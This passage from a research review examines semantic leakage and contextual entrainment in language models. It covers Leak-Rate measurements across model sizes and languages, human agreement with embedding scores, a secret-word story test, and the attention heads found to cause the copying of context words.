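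Tuning could also raise the Leak-Rate simply by making a model's answers less varied, much as lowering the temperature does. The Llama models leaked most under greedy decoding and generally leaked less as the temperature rose. This fits the earlier three-word example, where the colour's effect looked larger at low temperatures. At high temperatures, more of the outputs are also random choices unrelated to the concept, which split evenly between test and control and pull the Leak-Rate towards 50%. The log-odds shift at a fixed temperature could help distinguish a stronger association from less varied output, but Gonen and colleagues didn't report it.

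The OpenAI models showed no clear trend with temperature. Gonen and colleagues weren't sure the setting worked as expected, because OpenAI's service sometimes gave different outputs at a temperature of 0, which should always give the same output.

### Comparison with human judgement

To check the automatic scores, Gonen and colleagues had two native English speakers compare 109 pairs of outputs from GPT-4o and 109 from Llama 3 70B Instruct. The raters, who didn't know the study's purpose, chose the text closer to the concept or "neither".

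For the Llama model, the raters' choices gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% for the automatic measures. The real gap may be larger, because the raters saw outputs at a temperature of 0, where Llama models leak most, while the automatic figures match the averages over all four temperatures. Part of the gap is expected, because raters can answer "neither" when two texts seem equally related, and each such answer moves the human score towards 50%. Embedding similarity scores are almost never exactly tied.

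Gonen and colleagues also measured agreement on individual pairs with Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges order a set of items:

tau = share of item pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. The two raters agreed with each other at 0.68, and their average agreement with BERTScore was 0.39. If there were no ties, 0.68 would mean that 84% of the item pairs were in the same order, and 0.39 would mean about 70%. These percentages are only approximate, because the "neither" option was bound to produce ties.

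An agreement of 0.39 is high enough to support an average over many prompts, as long as the errors go in both directions, but too low to trust BERTScore's result for any one pair. The figure was also helped by counting differences in similarity of up to 0.03 as ties, to match people's greater tolerance.

### Hebrew and Chinese

Leakage also occurs in other languages and from one language to another. Native speakers helped Gonen and colleagues translate the prompts into Hebrew and Chinese. They replaced idioms that don't exist in the other language and looked for names with similar meanings, such as the Chinese for "little wheat" in place of "Rye". Other versions mixed languages, with the concept in Hebrew or Chinese and the rest of the prompt in English. GPT-4o still named "eucalyptus leaves" as the food, in English, when the koalas were mentioned in Hebrew or Chinese.

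The mixed prompts are evidence that meaning is involved. The Chinese word for "koala" looks nothing like "eucalyptus leaves", so GPT-4o can't have copied the answer from the prompt and must have connected the two across languages.

The Leak-Rates in percent from human judgements and from the three automatic measures were:

| Model and prompt | Human | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
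|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Hebrew | 70.6 to 78.4 | 60.6 | 53.5 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4o, Hebrew and English | 70.6 to 78.4 | 62.1 | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 70.6 to 78.4 | 67.6 | 48.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese and English | 70.6 to 78.4 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, Chinese | 66.5 | 73.4 | 54.1 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, Chinese and English | 61.5 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 85.6 |

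The four human scores for GPT-4o all fall within the range shown. Llama's Hebrew was too poor to evaluate.

GPT-4o shows no leakage in Chinese when measured with SentenceBERT, but 81% when measured with OpenAI's embeddings. SentenceBERT probably misses the leakage because it was trained mostly on English text.

In the last row, by contrast, human raters found less leakage than anywhere else in the table, but the automatic scores are among the highest. Poor outputs may be part of the reason. Gonen and colleagues mention six Chinese-English examples where a model just translated the prompt, and they treated these as neutral. An English translation of a sentence about koalas contains the word "koalas", so an embedding-based score would count it as leakage. Deleting repeated prompt text doesn't remove the translation, because it isn't a word-for-word repetition.

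### Stories and recipes

Most of the test prompts call for a few words. A concept has more opportunities to affect a longer text, but its effect is harder to score. Gonen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for stories about children with 23 different names. Melody, for example, lives in a music-filled home in Harmonyville and plays her violin for a bird. They also asked for recipes to make in a blue, green, red, white or yellow pan, ten times for each colour. Recipes for a red pan often contained tomatoes, peppers and paprika, while asparagus was common for a green pan and lemon for a yellow one. GPT-4o justified making chicken Alfredo in the white pan by claiming that white pans are often non-stick and ideal for creamy dishes.

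| GPT-4o | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories about named children | 78.7% | 60.9% | 76.1% |
| Recipes for coloured pans | 74.0% | 58.0% | 74.0% |

Before scoring the stories, Gonen and colleagues removed the child's name everywhere, even where it was an ordinary noun. Otherwise, every mention of Coral would have counted as a mention of coral. But this also removed real evidence, such as mentions of a coral reef. For the recipes, they removed only phrases such as "red pan" and kept "red pepper".

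The recipe figures come from just 50 outputs. A score of 58% means 29 out of 50, which could easily occur by chance if the outputs were unrelated. The 74% scores are more convincing, but with only five colours, a single strong association, such as blue with blueberries, could account for much of the difference.

### Model size

Larger models might leak more because they have learned more associations, or less because they are better at identifying relevant information. The Llama results don't settle the question. Among the Llama 2 base models, leakage rises with size as measured by BERTScore and OpenAI's embeddings, but the largest model has the lowest leakage score on SentenceBERT. Llama 3 70B Instruct leaks less than the 8B version on two of the three measures.

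Smilga ran her four smaller Qwen2.5 models on the original 109 prompts and 720 new ones about colours. She set the temperature to 0.5 and limited outputs to ten tokens. She used a compressed version of the 7B model because the full one didn't fit on her hardware.

| Qwen2.5 Instruct | Original prompts, BERTScore | Original prompts, SentenceBERT | Colour prompts, BERTScore | Colour prompts, SentenceBERT |
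|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 69.3% | 77.5% | 60.7% | 61.2% |
| 1.5B | 75.2% | 79.4% | 71.8% | 69.6% |
| 3B | 83.0% | 73.9% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| 7B | 74.8% | 80.6% | 73.4% | 66.4% |

Smilga concludes that smaller models leak less overall, though leakage does not fall steadily with size. The smallest model has the lowest score in three of the four columns, but the 3B model does not fit a simple trend, since it leaks most in those three columns and least in the fourth. On the original prompts, one similarity measure ranks the 3B model's outputs as leaking most, and another ranks the same outputs as leaking least.

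The 3B model's high scores come mostly from repetition. Given a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, it made the candles "tangerine orange" too. In one of the three groups of new prompts, the prompt named a colour and asked for another colour. There the 3B model scored 84% by BERTScore and 87% by SentenceBERT, while no other model exceeded 71%. Where a name or set expression only hinted at a colour, it had the lowest BERTScore result of the four models, 58%. Copying doesn't help with these prompts, because "rose-colored glasses" doesn't contain the expected answer, "pink".

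Leak-Rate doesn't distinguish copying from association by meaning, or show whether the copying is a mistake. Candles that match the icing are as plausible as the "green house" mentioned earlier, and both raise the score. A stricter version could report outputs that contain the concept word itself separately from those that don't.

The smallest model often ignores the colour, which distorts its scores in the other direction, because identical outputs count as ties and move the Leak-Rate towards 50%. A model that answered every prompt with "the" would score exactly 50%, the score that indicates no leakage.

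Without the 3B model, size still makes some difference to Smilga's scores, but results from Köprü and colleagues point in the opposite direction. They used SentenceBERT to measure semantic leakage on their own prompts, which put a whole sentence before the unfinished one. Of the three tuned Qwen models they tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct leaked most, scoring 87% on one set and 91% on another, while the 3B version scored 79% on both. Among the Llama base models, leakage fell from 83% at 1B to 69% at 8B. Köprü and colleagues also allowed outputs of up to 128 tokens and penalized repeated tokens, so their study differs from Smilga's in several ways. Neither study supports a general rule about size, and neither tested a model with more than 8 billion weights.

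### Expression leakage

Köprü and colleagues were mainly interested in expression leakage, where the mood of an irrelevant sentence carries over. Their sentiment classifier, trained on Twitter posts, gives a text three probabilities, for positive, neutral and negative. If the added sentence is negative, the pair counts as a leak when

P(negative) for the test output > P(negative) for the control output

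and likewise for positive sentences. The control prompt has no added sentence. They scored only the first sentence of each output, after removing any repetition of the prompt.

They tested twelve small Llama and Qwen models on two sets of prompts. People wrote the first set, which uses the 60 unfinished sentences described earlier. A program built the second by combining unfinished sentences with web sentences that the classifier had rated clearly positive, negative or neutral. The figures are for the base model first, then the instruction-tuned one.

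| Model | Prompts written by people | Prompts built by program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73% / 73% | 66% / 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% / 67% | 64% / 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% / 65% | 61% / 66% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74% / 77% | 76% / 82% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70% / 73% | 73% / 75% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 68% / 67% | 71% / 69% |

Expression leakage fell as models got larger, except in the Llama base models on the prompts written by people, where it stayed about the same. Instruction tuning reduced leakage by 8 or 9 points in the two larger Llama models on the prompts written by people, but increased it in five of the six models on the other prompts.

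The scores probably overstate how much of the mood carries over. Suppose adding any sentence makes the output more like a story, and therefore more emotional. The classifier's probabilities might change from 20% positive, 60% neutral and 20% negative to 30%, 40% and 30%. Any positive or negative sentence would then count as a leak because the probability of its mood rose, even though its mood made no difference to the output.

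A comparison with the neutral sentences could rule this out, but Köprü and colleagues excluded them from the expression leakage rate. In the prompts written by people, they matched the lengths fairly well, at 8 to 9 tokens for each kind of sentence. In the other set, neutral sentences averaged about 16 tokens and positive ones about 10.

Negative sentences leaked more than positive ones, especially in base models. Köprü and colleagues suggest that negative wording gives a model stronger cues. The unfinished sentences may also contribute. "Her passion is" already suggests a positive ending, so a cheerful sentence before it can hardly make the output more positive, but a sentence about lost keys can easily make it less positive.

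### What the control prompt should contain

Expression leakage and Leak-Rate both have a problem with the control. "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" differs from "His favorite food is" in more than the word "koalas". It also has an extra sentence, is about twice as long, and mentions an animal. Any of these differences could change the answer. For example, the longer prompt might bring out more unusual foods in general, some of which would happen to be closer to "koalas" than pizza is.

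Gonen and colleagues kept most controls as simple as possible, but made the controls for longer prompts more similar to the test prompts. For example, one test prompt begins with a woman's field trip to the zoo and ends with a picture on her sister's new shirt. Its control removes only "to the zoo".

As mentioned earlier, the appendix by Chen and colleagues is inconsistent about the control for the prompts about Henry and Michael. Their main text agrees with the printed templates, so they most likely used the final sentence alone as the control. If so, their Leak-Rates are well above 50%, measured by the same loose standard as most of the earlier ones.

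Chen and colleagues did use general terms for their gender prompts, such as "some store" in place of "a cosmetics store". Even then, places and activities with no gender stereotype shifted the log-odds by up to 0.48 in one model, and the researchers acknowledge that the controls don't match perfectly. A small shift could therefore come from the wording alone.

A prompt that names a different concept is a better control than one that names no concept. A researcher could compare the answers for a man who likes koalas with the answers for a man who likes pandas, and check which set is closer to "koalas". The two prompts would have the same length and structure, and both would name an animal. If the koala answers mentioned eucalyptus and the panda answers mentioned bamboo, neither the extra sentence nor the mention of an animal could explain the difference.

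### How many observations there really are

Gonen and colleagues report that the scores are above 50% with p < 10^−100, meaning that chance would almost never produce such a result. A test on 109 values couldn't give a p-value this small, so they must have treated thousands of outputs as separate observations. But the outputs aren't independent. If "koalas" leads to "eucalyptus" once, it will probably do so again, so ten such answers provide little more evidence than one about how the model would handle other prompts.

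The standard error, which indicates how far a score might be off by chance, shows how much this matters. For a Leak-Rate of 70%:

4,360 independent outputs: √(0.7 × 0.3 / 4,360) = 0.7 percentage points

109 independent prompts: √(0.7 × 0.3 / 109) = 4.4 percentage points

The second figure applies if all 40 outputs for a prompt agree, and the true value lies between the two. Even in the worst case, 70% is more than four standard errors above 50%, and the lowest score in the English table, 61.2%, is more than two above, so chance is unlikely to explain the leakage itself.

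Differences between models are much less secure. GPT-4o and GPT-4 are about six points apart by BERTScore, and a different set of 109 prompts might reverse their order. On the original prompts, Smilga's 1.5B and 7B models differ by the equivalent of half a prompt. The finding about instruction tuning is more secure because it rests on five comparisons. If tuning had no effect, five independent pairs would all show an increase only 1 time in 32. However, the five Llama pairs share their prompts and much of their design, so they aren't fully independent.

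Many of the prompts also overlap, using the same template with a different animal or colour. The researchers chose concepts with strong associations because these were likely to leak. A Leak-Rate of 75% on these prompts doesn't estimate how often leakage affects ordinary conversations.

### Measurements on newer models

The newest model with a published Leak-Rate appears to be Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, which Chen and colleagues tested. The nearest measurement on later models uses a different test. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a word and asked them for a short story. A model then read two stories prompted by different words and had to decide which one went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

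This test solves the control problem because the two stories come from prompts that differ in only one word. It also uses a reader instead of an embedding. The order of the stories biased the reader, so Holtzman and West showed each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect. When they used only one order, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the first story 76% of the time.

In one condition, the prompt stated "Your word is" followed by the word. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote stories that their readers matched correctly 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. Holtzman and West treat this condition as equivalent to semantic leakage, which is doubtful because someone who supplies the word "violin" and then asks for a story probably wants a story about a violin. A high score may just show that the model followed the request.

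In the other, more informative conditions, the prompt called the word a secret and told the model not to mention or hint at it. The table's middle columns show how often the reader chose the right story, and the last column shows how often a model named the exact word within 20 guesses.

| Model | Secret in the system prompt | Secret in the user's message | Exact word named, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
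| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 88.6% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 79.5% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 93.6% | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 86.9% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 55.5% | 1 |

The stories never contained the secret word. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens, and the reader named the word on its first guess. Copying can't explain this, and neither can sycophancy, since the user had asked the model to hide the word. But the instruction to hide the word made it important, so the result doesn't show that a passing mention of a lighthouse would have the same effect.

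These percentages are less precise than they look. Each comes from 420 trials, but the 15 words give only 105 pairs of stories, each used four times, so one unusual story affects 56 trials. The results also held up with two other lists of words, which is more reassuring than the number of trials. With 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list, the four models that had scored above 70% scored between 60% and 70%.

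GPT-5.4 scored below 50% with all three lists. Holtzman and West interpret this as leakage in reverse, where the reader detects a trace of the secret but draws the wrong conclusion. But Opus 4.6 matched GPT-5.4's stories correctly 43% of the time and DeepSeek V3.2 50%, so GPT-5.4's stories may simply have leaked less than the other models'.

The evidence for reverse leakage is stronger when the prompt told the model to avoid every association with the word. Under that instruction, GPT-5.4 scored 8.8%, and most other models scored between 20% and 30%. With "patience" as the secret, Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. A reader looking for patience would pick the other story, but the word still influenced this one by pushing it away from patience. A Leak-Rate near 50% could likewise come from a mixture of answers that move towards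 the concept and answers that move away from it.

Leakage depended heavily on the type of text. Short jokes showed none, because the models kept telling the same ones. Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms making up everything for 11 of the 15 secrets. Five-paragraph essays showed no leakage in most models either, although they were nearly as long as the stories.

Holtzman and West also report that leakage grows sharply with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed none, while a 70-billion-weight model reached 84%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion weights to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. But the same model normally wrote and read the stories, so a small model could score 50% because it reads poorly. Chen and colleagues, who used embeddings to compare short answers, found clear leakage in 3B and 8B Llama models of the same generations. Having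 one strong model read all the stories would show whether small models leak less or are just worse at detecting leaks.

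## Repetition of words from the context

After "He likes yellow", a language model is more likely to write "school bus driver" and also more likely to write "yellow" again. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named the second effect "contextual entrainment". All five models they tested were more likely to write words that had already appeared in the context, even words unrelated to the question.

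A model must have learned what goes with yellow to write "school bus" because of the colour, but not to repeat the word "yellow" from the prompt. Both outputs raise the Leak-Rate, so some of the published leakage could be plain copying.

Entrainment also differs from distraction, which is a loss of accuracy caused by irrelevant material. Niu and colleagues point out that "irrelevant" covers very different sentences. Neither "Messi is a football player" nor "Japan is in Asia" answers the question of which continent Greece is on, but only the second names a continent that a model could wrongly give as the answer. Entrainment is easier to define because it is a change in one word's logit, whether or not the final answer changes.

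### The effect of one random word

The questions came from LRE, a collection of more than 10,000 facts grouped by relation, such as countries and their capitals. Niu and colleagues used 15 of its 47 relations and put one of four kinds of context before each question. For "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the contexts were:

| Context | Example | Word measured |
|---|---|---|
| Related fact | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
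| Irrelevant fact | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random word | Promotion | Promotion |
| False statement | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights, all from 2024 or earlier. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Context | Rise in the context word's logit | Its probability without and with the context | Probability of the correct answer without and with the context |
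|---|---|---|---|
| Related fact | 4.1 | 0.5% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant fact | 4.9 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random word | 4.0 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

A rise of 4 in a word's logit makes the word about 55 times as probable relative to a word whose logit is unchanged. Across the five models, irrelevant facts and random words made the context word about 10 to 100 times as probable on average, from starting probabilities of roughly 0.00001 to 0.0004. Related words became only about four to seven times as probable, but their starting probabilities were much higher.

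The probabilities stay small despite these large factors. Llama-3.1-8B would answer the mango question with a word like "Promotion" about once in 280 attempts (0.35%). Entrainment is more likely to change an answer when the repeated word is already plausible, such as "white" for the inside of a fruit.

The related facts also made the correct answer more probable. Without a context, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russia's primary language, its top answers included "Spanish". Niu and colleagues attribute this improvement to the context's relevance, but their detailed results for questions about languages show the same improvement, from 23% to 56%, after related and irrelevant facts. Any plain factual sentence may have been enough to suggest that a literal answer was wanted.

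False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. Before a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia". Niu and colleagues see this as a warning about misinformation, but the false statement was about Japan, so the result doesn't show that a model accepted a false claim about Greece.

They call entrainment "mechanistic" because they see no linguistic or factual reason for a random word to become more probable. But there may be a statistical reason. A rare word that has appeared once in a document is much more likely than usual to appear again, so a model that favours words already in the context will often predict real text better. In terms of co-occurrence, a word is strongly associated with itself. Training could therefore produce entrainment in the same way it produces the link between "yellow" and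 "school bus", even if the two effects use different parts of the network.

### Why induction heads are not enough

Some attention heads copy from the context. Induction heads, for example, complete a sequence when its beginning recurs. If a text contains the meaningless tokens "Category 40 ids node struction" and later repeats "Category 40 ids node", a model predicts "struction".

Repeating a sequence from the context takes two attention heads in different layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a head in an early layer records in each token's column which token came before it. If "node" was followed by "struction" earlier in the context, the column of "struction" records "node". When "node" appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the column with that record and raises the logit of "struction".

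Adam Scherlis tested this account in small two-layer models, in a replication described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). He replaced the early head's learned attention with a rule to attend to the previous token, which recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. For the induction head, a simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and a rule that also matched two tokens in a row added another 10%.

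Induction heads could contribute to some of the entrainment that Niu and colleagues measured. In the banana example, "are" comes just before "white" and is also the last word before the answer, so an induction head could match the two occurrences of "are" and raise the probability of "white". But the probability of "Promotion" also rose, even though it is the first word in its prompt and has no preceding word that could recur.

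The primer also describes heads that raise the logit of the token they attend to. Such a head could produce entrainment without any match, because softmax gives every earlier token at least a little attention.

### Finding the entrainment heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 in total. Niu and colleagues looked for a set of heads that they could switch off to stop entrainment. Testing the heads one at a time would miss those that work together, and there are far too many possible sets to try them all. Their method, differentiable masking, lets training find the set while the model's own weights stay fixed:

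1. Attach a switch to every head. When the switch is off, the head's output is multiplied by zero.
2. Give each switch an adjustable number that determines how likely it is to be off, and add random noise so that training tries different combinations.
3. Run prompts with a distracting context through the model and compute a loss from the answers.
4. Adjust the numbers to reduce the loss, and repeat.

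A switch that is either on or off gives training no gradual change to follow. The software therefore uses real on-or-off switches when it runs the model, but treats them as dimmers when it works out the adjustments. The loss is roughly

loss = logit(distracting word) − logit(correct answer) + share of heads switched off

The last term penalizes large sets only slightly. Switching off one more head adds about 0.001 to the loss, so even a tiny improvement in the answers would outweigh it. Niu and colleagues also preferred smaller sets when they chose among the results of 500 rounds of training. They tested the chosen set on facts that the search had not used.

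For capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Across the 15 relations, it selected from 30 heads (2.9%) for the languages of countries to 110 (10.7%) for the companies behind products.

### What switching them off did

These are the averages for the test questions about capitals:

| | All heads on, no context | All heads on, with context | 36 heads off, no context | 36 heads off, with context |
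|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

The context raised the distracting word's logit by 4.24 with all heads on, but by only 0.14 with the 36 heads off. The context still helped the correct capital when those heads were off. However, the correct capital ranked first in all four conditions, so there were no wrong answers to fix in this test.

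Switching off the heads somewhat reduced performance on other tasks. When Niu and colleagues tested spelling correction and translation with a few examples in the prompt, the share of prompts with the correct answer among the top three tokens fell by about 1 to 3 percentage points. On ten subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the average score fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, though the virology score fell further, from 51.2% to 46.3%.

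It is less clear how much the removal harms answers to other factual questions. In the published table, accuracy for the top three answers equals accuracy for the top ten in all 15 relations after the removal, which is probably a mistake. Accuracy for the top answer alone stayed at 94% for capitals, fell from 72% to 54.5% for the countries of landmarks, and rose from 37% to 60.3% for languages. Niu and colleagues consider this measure too unstable to be useful because a question can have several right answers. For instance, "green" counts as wrong for the outside of an apple if the dataset expects "red". That problem seems less likely to explain the 17.5-point fall for landmarks, since most landmarks are in only one country.

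### Shared heads

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a task because the search found different heads for each relation, but their own repeat runs weaken this argument. Five more searches on capitals alone each selected between 60 and 96 heads. Any two of those runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that at least one of them had selected. This overlap is far more than the 3% to 5% expected by chance, but two searches can still select quite different heads for the same relation.

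Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested specificity more directly by switching off the heads found for one relation and measuring the effect on others. They used 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B and limited each set to 80 heads. Their main measure was

recovery = gain from switching the heads off / loss caused by the context

Both quantities refer to the correct answer's lead over the distracting word. If a context reduces the lead from 10 logits to 6 and switching off some heads brings it back to 9, the lead has regained 3 of the 4 lost logits, so recovery is 0.75.

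Heads found on the relation being tested had an average recovery of 1.40, and heads found on a mixture of all the relations did slightly better, at 1.46. Of the 80 heads in the mixed set, 75 were also selected in at least one single-relation search. Heads that the searches rarely selected had almost no effect, with a recovery of 0.08. Much of the effect therefore comes from heads that serve many relations. Specificity still matters somewhat, since heads found on a single relation worked best on that relation, less well on similar ones and worst on unrelated ones.

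Values above 1 mean that the correct answer had a larger lead than it did without the context. The search selects heads for any increase in the lead, so some of them may do something other than copy. The mixed set also left ordinary fact completion nearly unchanged, while the sets found on single relations impaired it more. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads the model needs for recalling facts of that kind.

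The results apply only to prompts where the model initially preferred the correct answer and the context reduced that answer's lead by at least 0.5. About 76% of the test prompts met both conditions, but only 49% of the prompts about attributes such as colour and shape did.

### Larger models

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion weights. They fitted the rise in the context word's logit, E, to a power law in the number of weights, N:

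E(N) = a × N^b

A negative b means that entrainment weakens as models grow. For false statements b was −0.33, so doubling a model's size reduced the rise by about 20%. For random words b was +0.22, so doubling the size increased the rise by about 16%.

The table also shows the correct answer's lead over the context word, in logits, after the model received the context. A negative lead means the context word had the higher logit.

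| Context before "The capital of Germany is" | Rise in the context word's logit, 111M → 13B | Lead of the correct answer, 111M → 13B |
|---|---|---|
| False statement ("The capital of Germany is Munich.") | 9.69 → 2.30 | −5.53 → 1.03 |
| Related fact ("The capital of France is Paris.") | 7.06 → 3.90 | −4.09 → 4.37 |
| Irrelevant fact ("Dolphins are mammals.") | 3.02 → 4.61 | 3.33 → 5.96 |
| Random word ("Telescope.") | 0.82 → 1.97 | 5.54 → 8.24 |

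Six Pythia models showed the same four trends. Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The last column shows that the largest model was still less likely than the smallest to be misled by any of the four contexts. It raised the random word's logit more, but the correct answer's lead also grew because the larger model had learned the answers better.

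They suggest that larger models copy more strongly but are also better at suppressing words that conflict with what the models learned in training. They did not look inside the models to check this. About a third of the fall for false statements has a simpler explanation, which is that the false answers' logits were already higher without any context in the largest model and so had less room to rise.

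The false statements here also differ from those that Niu and colleagues used. "The capital of Germany is Munich" is a claim about what the question asks, so a model can reject it using its own knowledge, but it has no such reason to reject "yellow" in a prompt about a man who likes it. Leakage prompts seem closer to the irrelevant facts, for which entrainment grew with model size. However, both model families date from 2023, and none of the models had instruction tuning.

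### Whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measurement to whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. For example, they put "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how likely a model was to reply with the sentence about Paris. Their score is the average change per token:

entrainment = average log P(token) with the context − average log P(token) without it

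They also used opinions from the World Values Survey. One context was a statement about wanting neighbours who share the speaker's language and customs, followed by a question about the importance of family. In the Qwen3 models, entrainment on these opinions fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion weights to 3.35 at 32 billion, which means each token of the repeated statement became about 50 times as probable in the smallest model and 29 times as probable in the largest.

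Liu and Chu then scored statements that were not in the prompt, including one that gave the opposite opinion on the context's subject. That statement's score rose by about 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest model of each family and by 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. They interpret this to mean that small models rely more on repeated tokens and large models more on a representation of the topic.

If this is right, leakage could grow with model size while copying shrinks. But two opinions about immigrant neighbours probably share words such as "immigrants", and entrainment would also make those words more likely. A supportive answer to the family question should share fewer words with the context, and its score rose much less, from 0.06 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.27 in the largest. Scoring only tokens that are absent from the context would better separate leakage from copying.

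The context also affected models' free-form answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 79% of the factual questions correctly with no context, 45% after a true statement about something else, and 22% after a false statement about the subject of the question. The instruction-tuned version scored 79%, 73% and 55% in the same conditions, so tuning made the drop in accuracy much smaller.

Liu and Chu repeated the search for heads in three base models and their tuned versions. They ran it separately on 16 relations and kept the heads selected in at least eight searches. Switching off these shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, reduced entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11 on average. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points on questions without a context and rose by 3.8 points on questions with one. Switching off the same number of random heads left entrainment almost unchanged.

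A true but irrelevant statement cut the accuracy of the base version of Gemma-2-9B from 61.5% to 7.8%. Switching off the heads found for each relation removed more than three quarters of the model's entrainment, but accuracy recovered only to 9.5%, so something other than the tendency to repeat the statement must have caused most of the drop.

### How much leakage could be repetition

Entrainment can't directly explain the clearest examples of leakage, such as "eucalyptus leaves" after a mention of koalas in Hebrew or the secret-word stories of Holtzman and West, because these outputs don't repeat the concept word. An average Leak-Rate may still include much copying, as the matching orange candles from a small Qwen model suggest. There seems to be no published count of how many leaking outputs contain the concept word, though it would be easy to produce one from saved outputs. Suppose the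 test output is closer to the concept in 70 of 100 pairs and the control output is closer in the other 30, for a Leak-Rate of 70%. If 15 of the 70 test outputs repeat the concept word, scoring those pairs as ties would reduce the rate to 62.5%. This estimate would be cautious because an output can repeat a word and also contain a real leak.

Entrainment could also start a leak that then continues by association. If it leads a model to write "yellow" after "He works as a", "cab driver" is a natural way to finish the phrase. Removing outputs that contain the word would catch this case but miss any influence on the model's internal processing that never appears in the text, so entrainment's role also has to be studied inside the network.

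### Following an association through the network

An example from Niu and colleagues suggests that entrainment heads may carry associations as well as repeated words. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the false statement "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" before a question about the capital of Nigeria. "Moscow" became the fourth most likely answer, and "Berlin" the second, although "Berlin" was not in the prompt. The model must have connected "Berlin" with "Germany" and "capital". Switching off the 36 heads moved "Berlin" down to 53rd place and "Moscow" to 68th.

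This result comes from a single prompt, but it matters for distinguishing entrainment from leakage. If the same heads pass on both "Moscow" and the link to "Berlin", removing them might reduce leakage too. The search could also have selected heads that support capital cities in general, because its loss rewards anything that lowers a rival answer's score, and the rivals in this relation are other capitals.

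*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) gives a more detailed account of how irrelevant context shapes a wrong answer. It reports that models first represent the general class of answer, such as "languages", and then narrow it to a specific answer, such as "Japanese". Two pathways compete to supply the features for that choice, one based on the question and the other on cues from the context.

This account would fit the koala example well. "His favorite food is" calls for a food, and "koalas" in the context could narrow the choice to eucalyptus. Like many leaks, the answer would be the right kind of thing but unsuitable for a person. However, *Stochastic Chameleons* studied questions about facts, so applying its account to people's tastes is only a guess.

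There is also evidence that models use different attention heads to copy meaning and exact wording. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy word for word, from concept induction heads, which transfer the representation of a whole concept. When the researchers disabled each group in turn by replacing its outputs with their averages, they found that concept heads were vital for tasks that depend on word meaning and that token heads were important for copying random tokens exactly. A concept head might carry the meaning of a Hebrew word for "koala" to the end of an English prompt. Another part of the model would have to link koalas to eucalyptus, because concept heads pass on a concept rather than something associated with it.

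Researchers can look for that link in individual heads. They can convert a head's output for one attended word into scores for the whole vocabulary, which show the words the head makes more likely. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this method to examine relations between words in InternLM2-1.8B, which has 384 heads. For the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", the method could show whether any head that attends to "yellow" directly raises the score of "school" or "bus".

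### An experiment to separate the two effects

A combined experiment would measure copying and association on the same prompts. It needs a model with public weights and two prompts of the same form, such as "He likes yellow. He works as a" and "He likes purple. He works as a". The researchers would record the logits of "yellow", "school" and an unrelated word such as "bank" after each prompt. The difference in the logit of "yellow" between the prompts, relative to that of "bank", would measure mainly entrainment. The same comparison for "school" would measure leakage, because "school" is in neither prompt.

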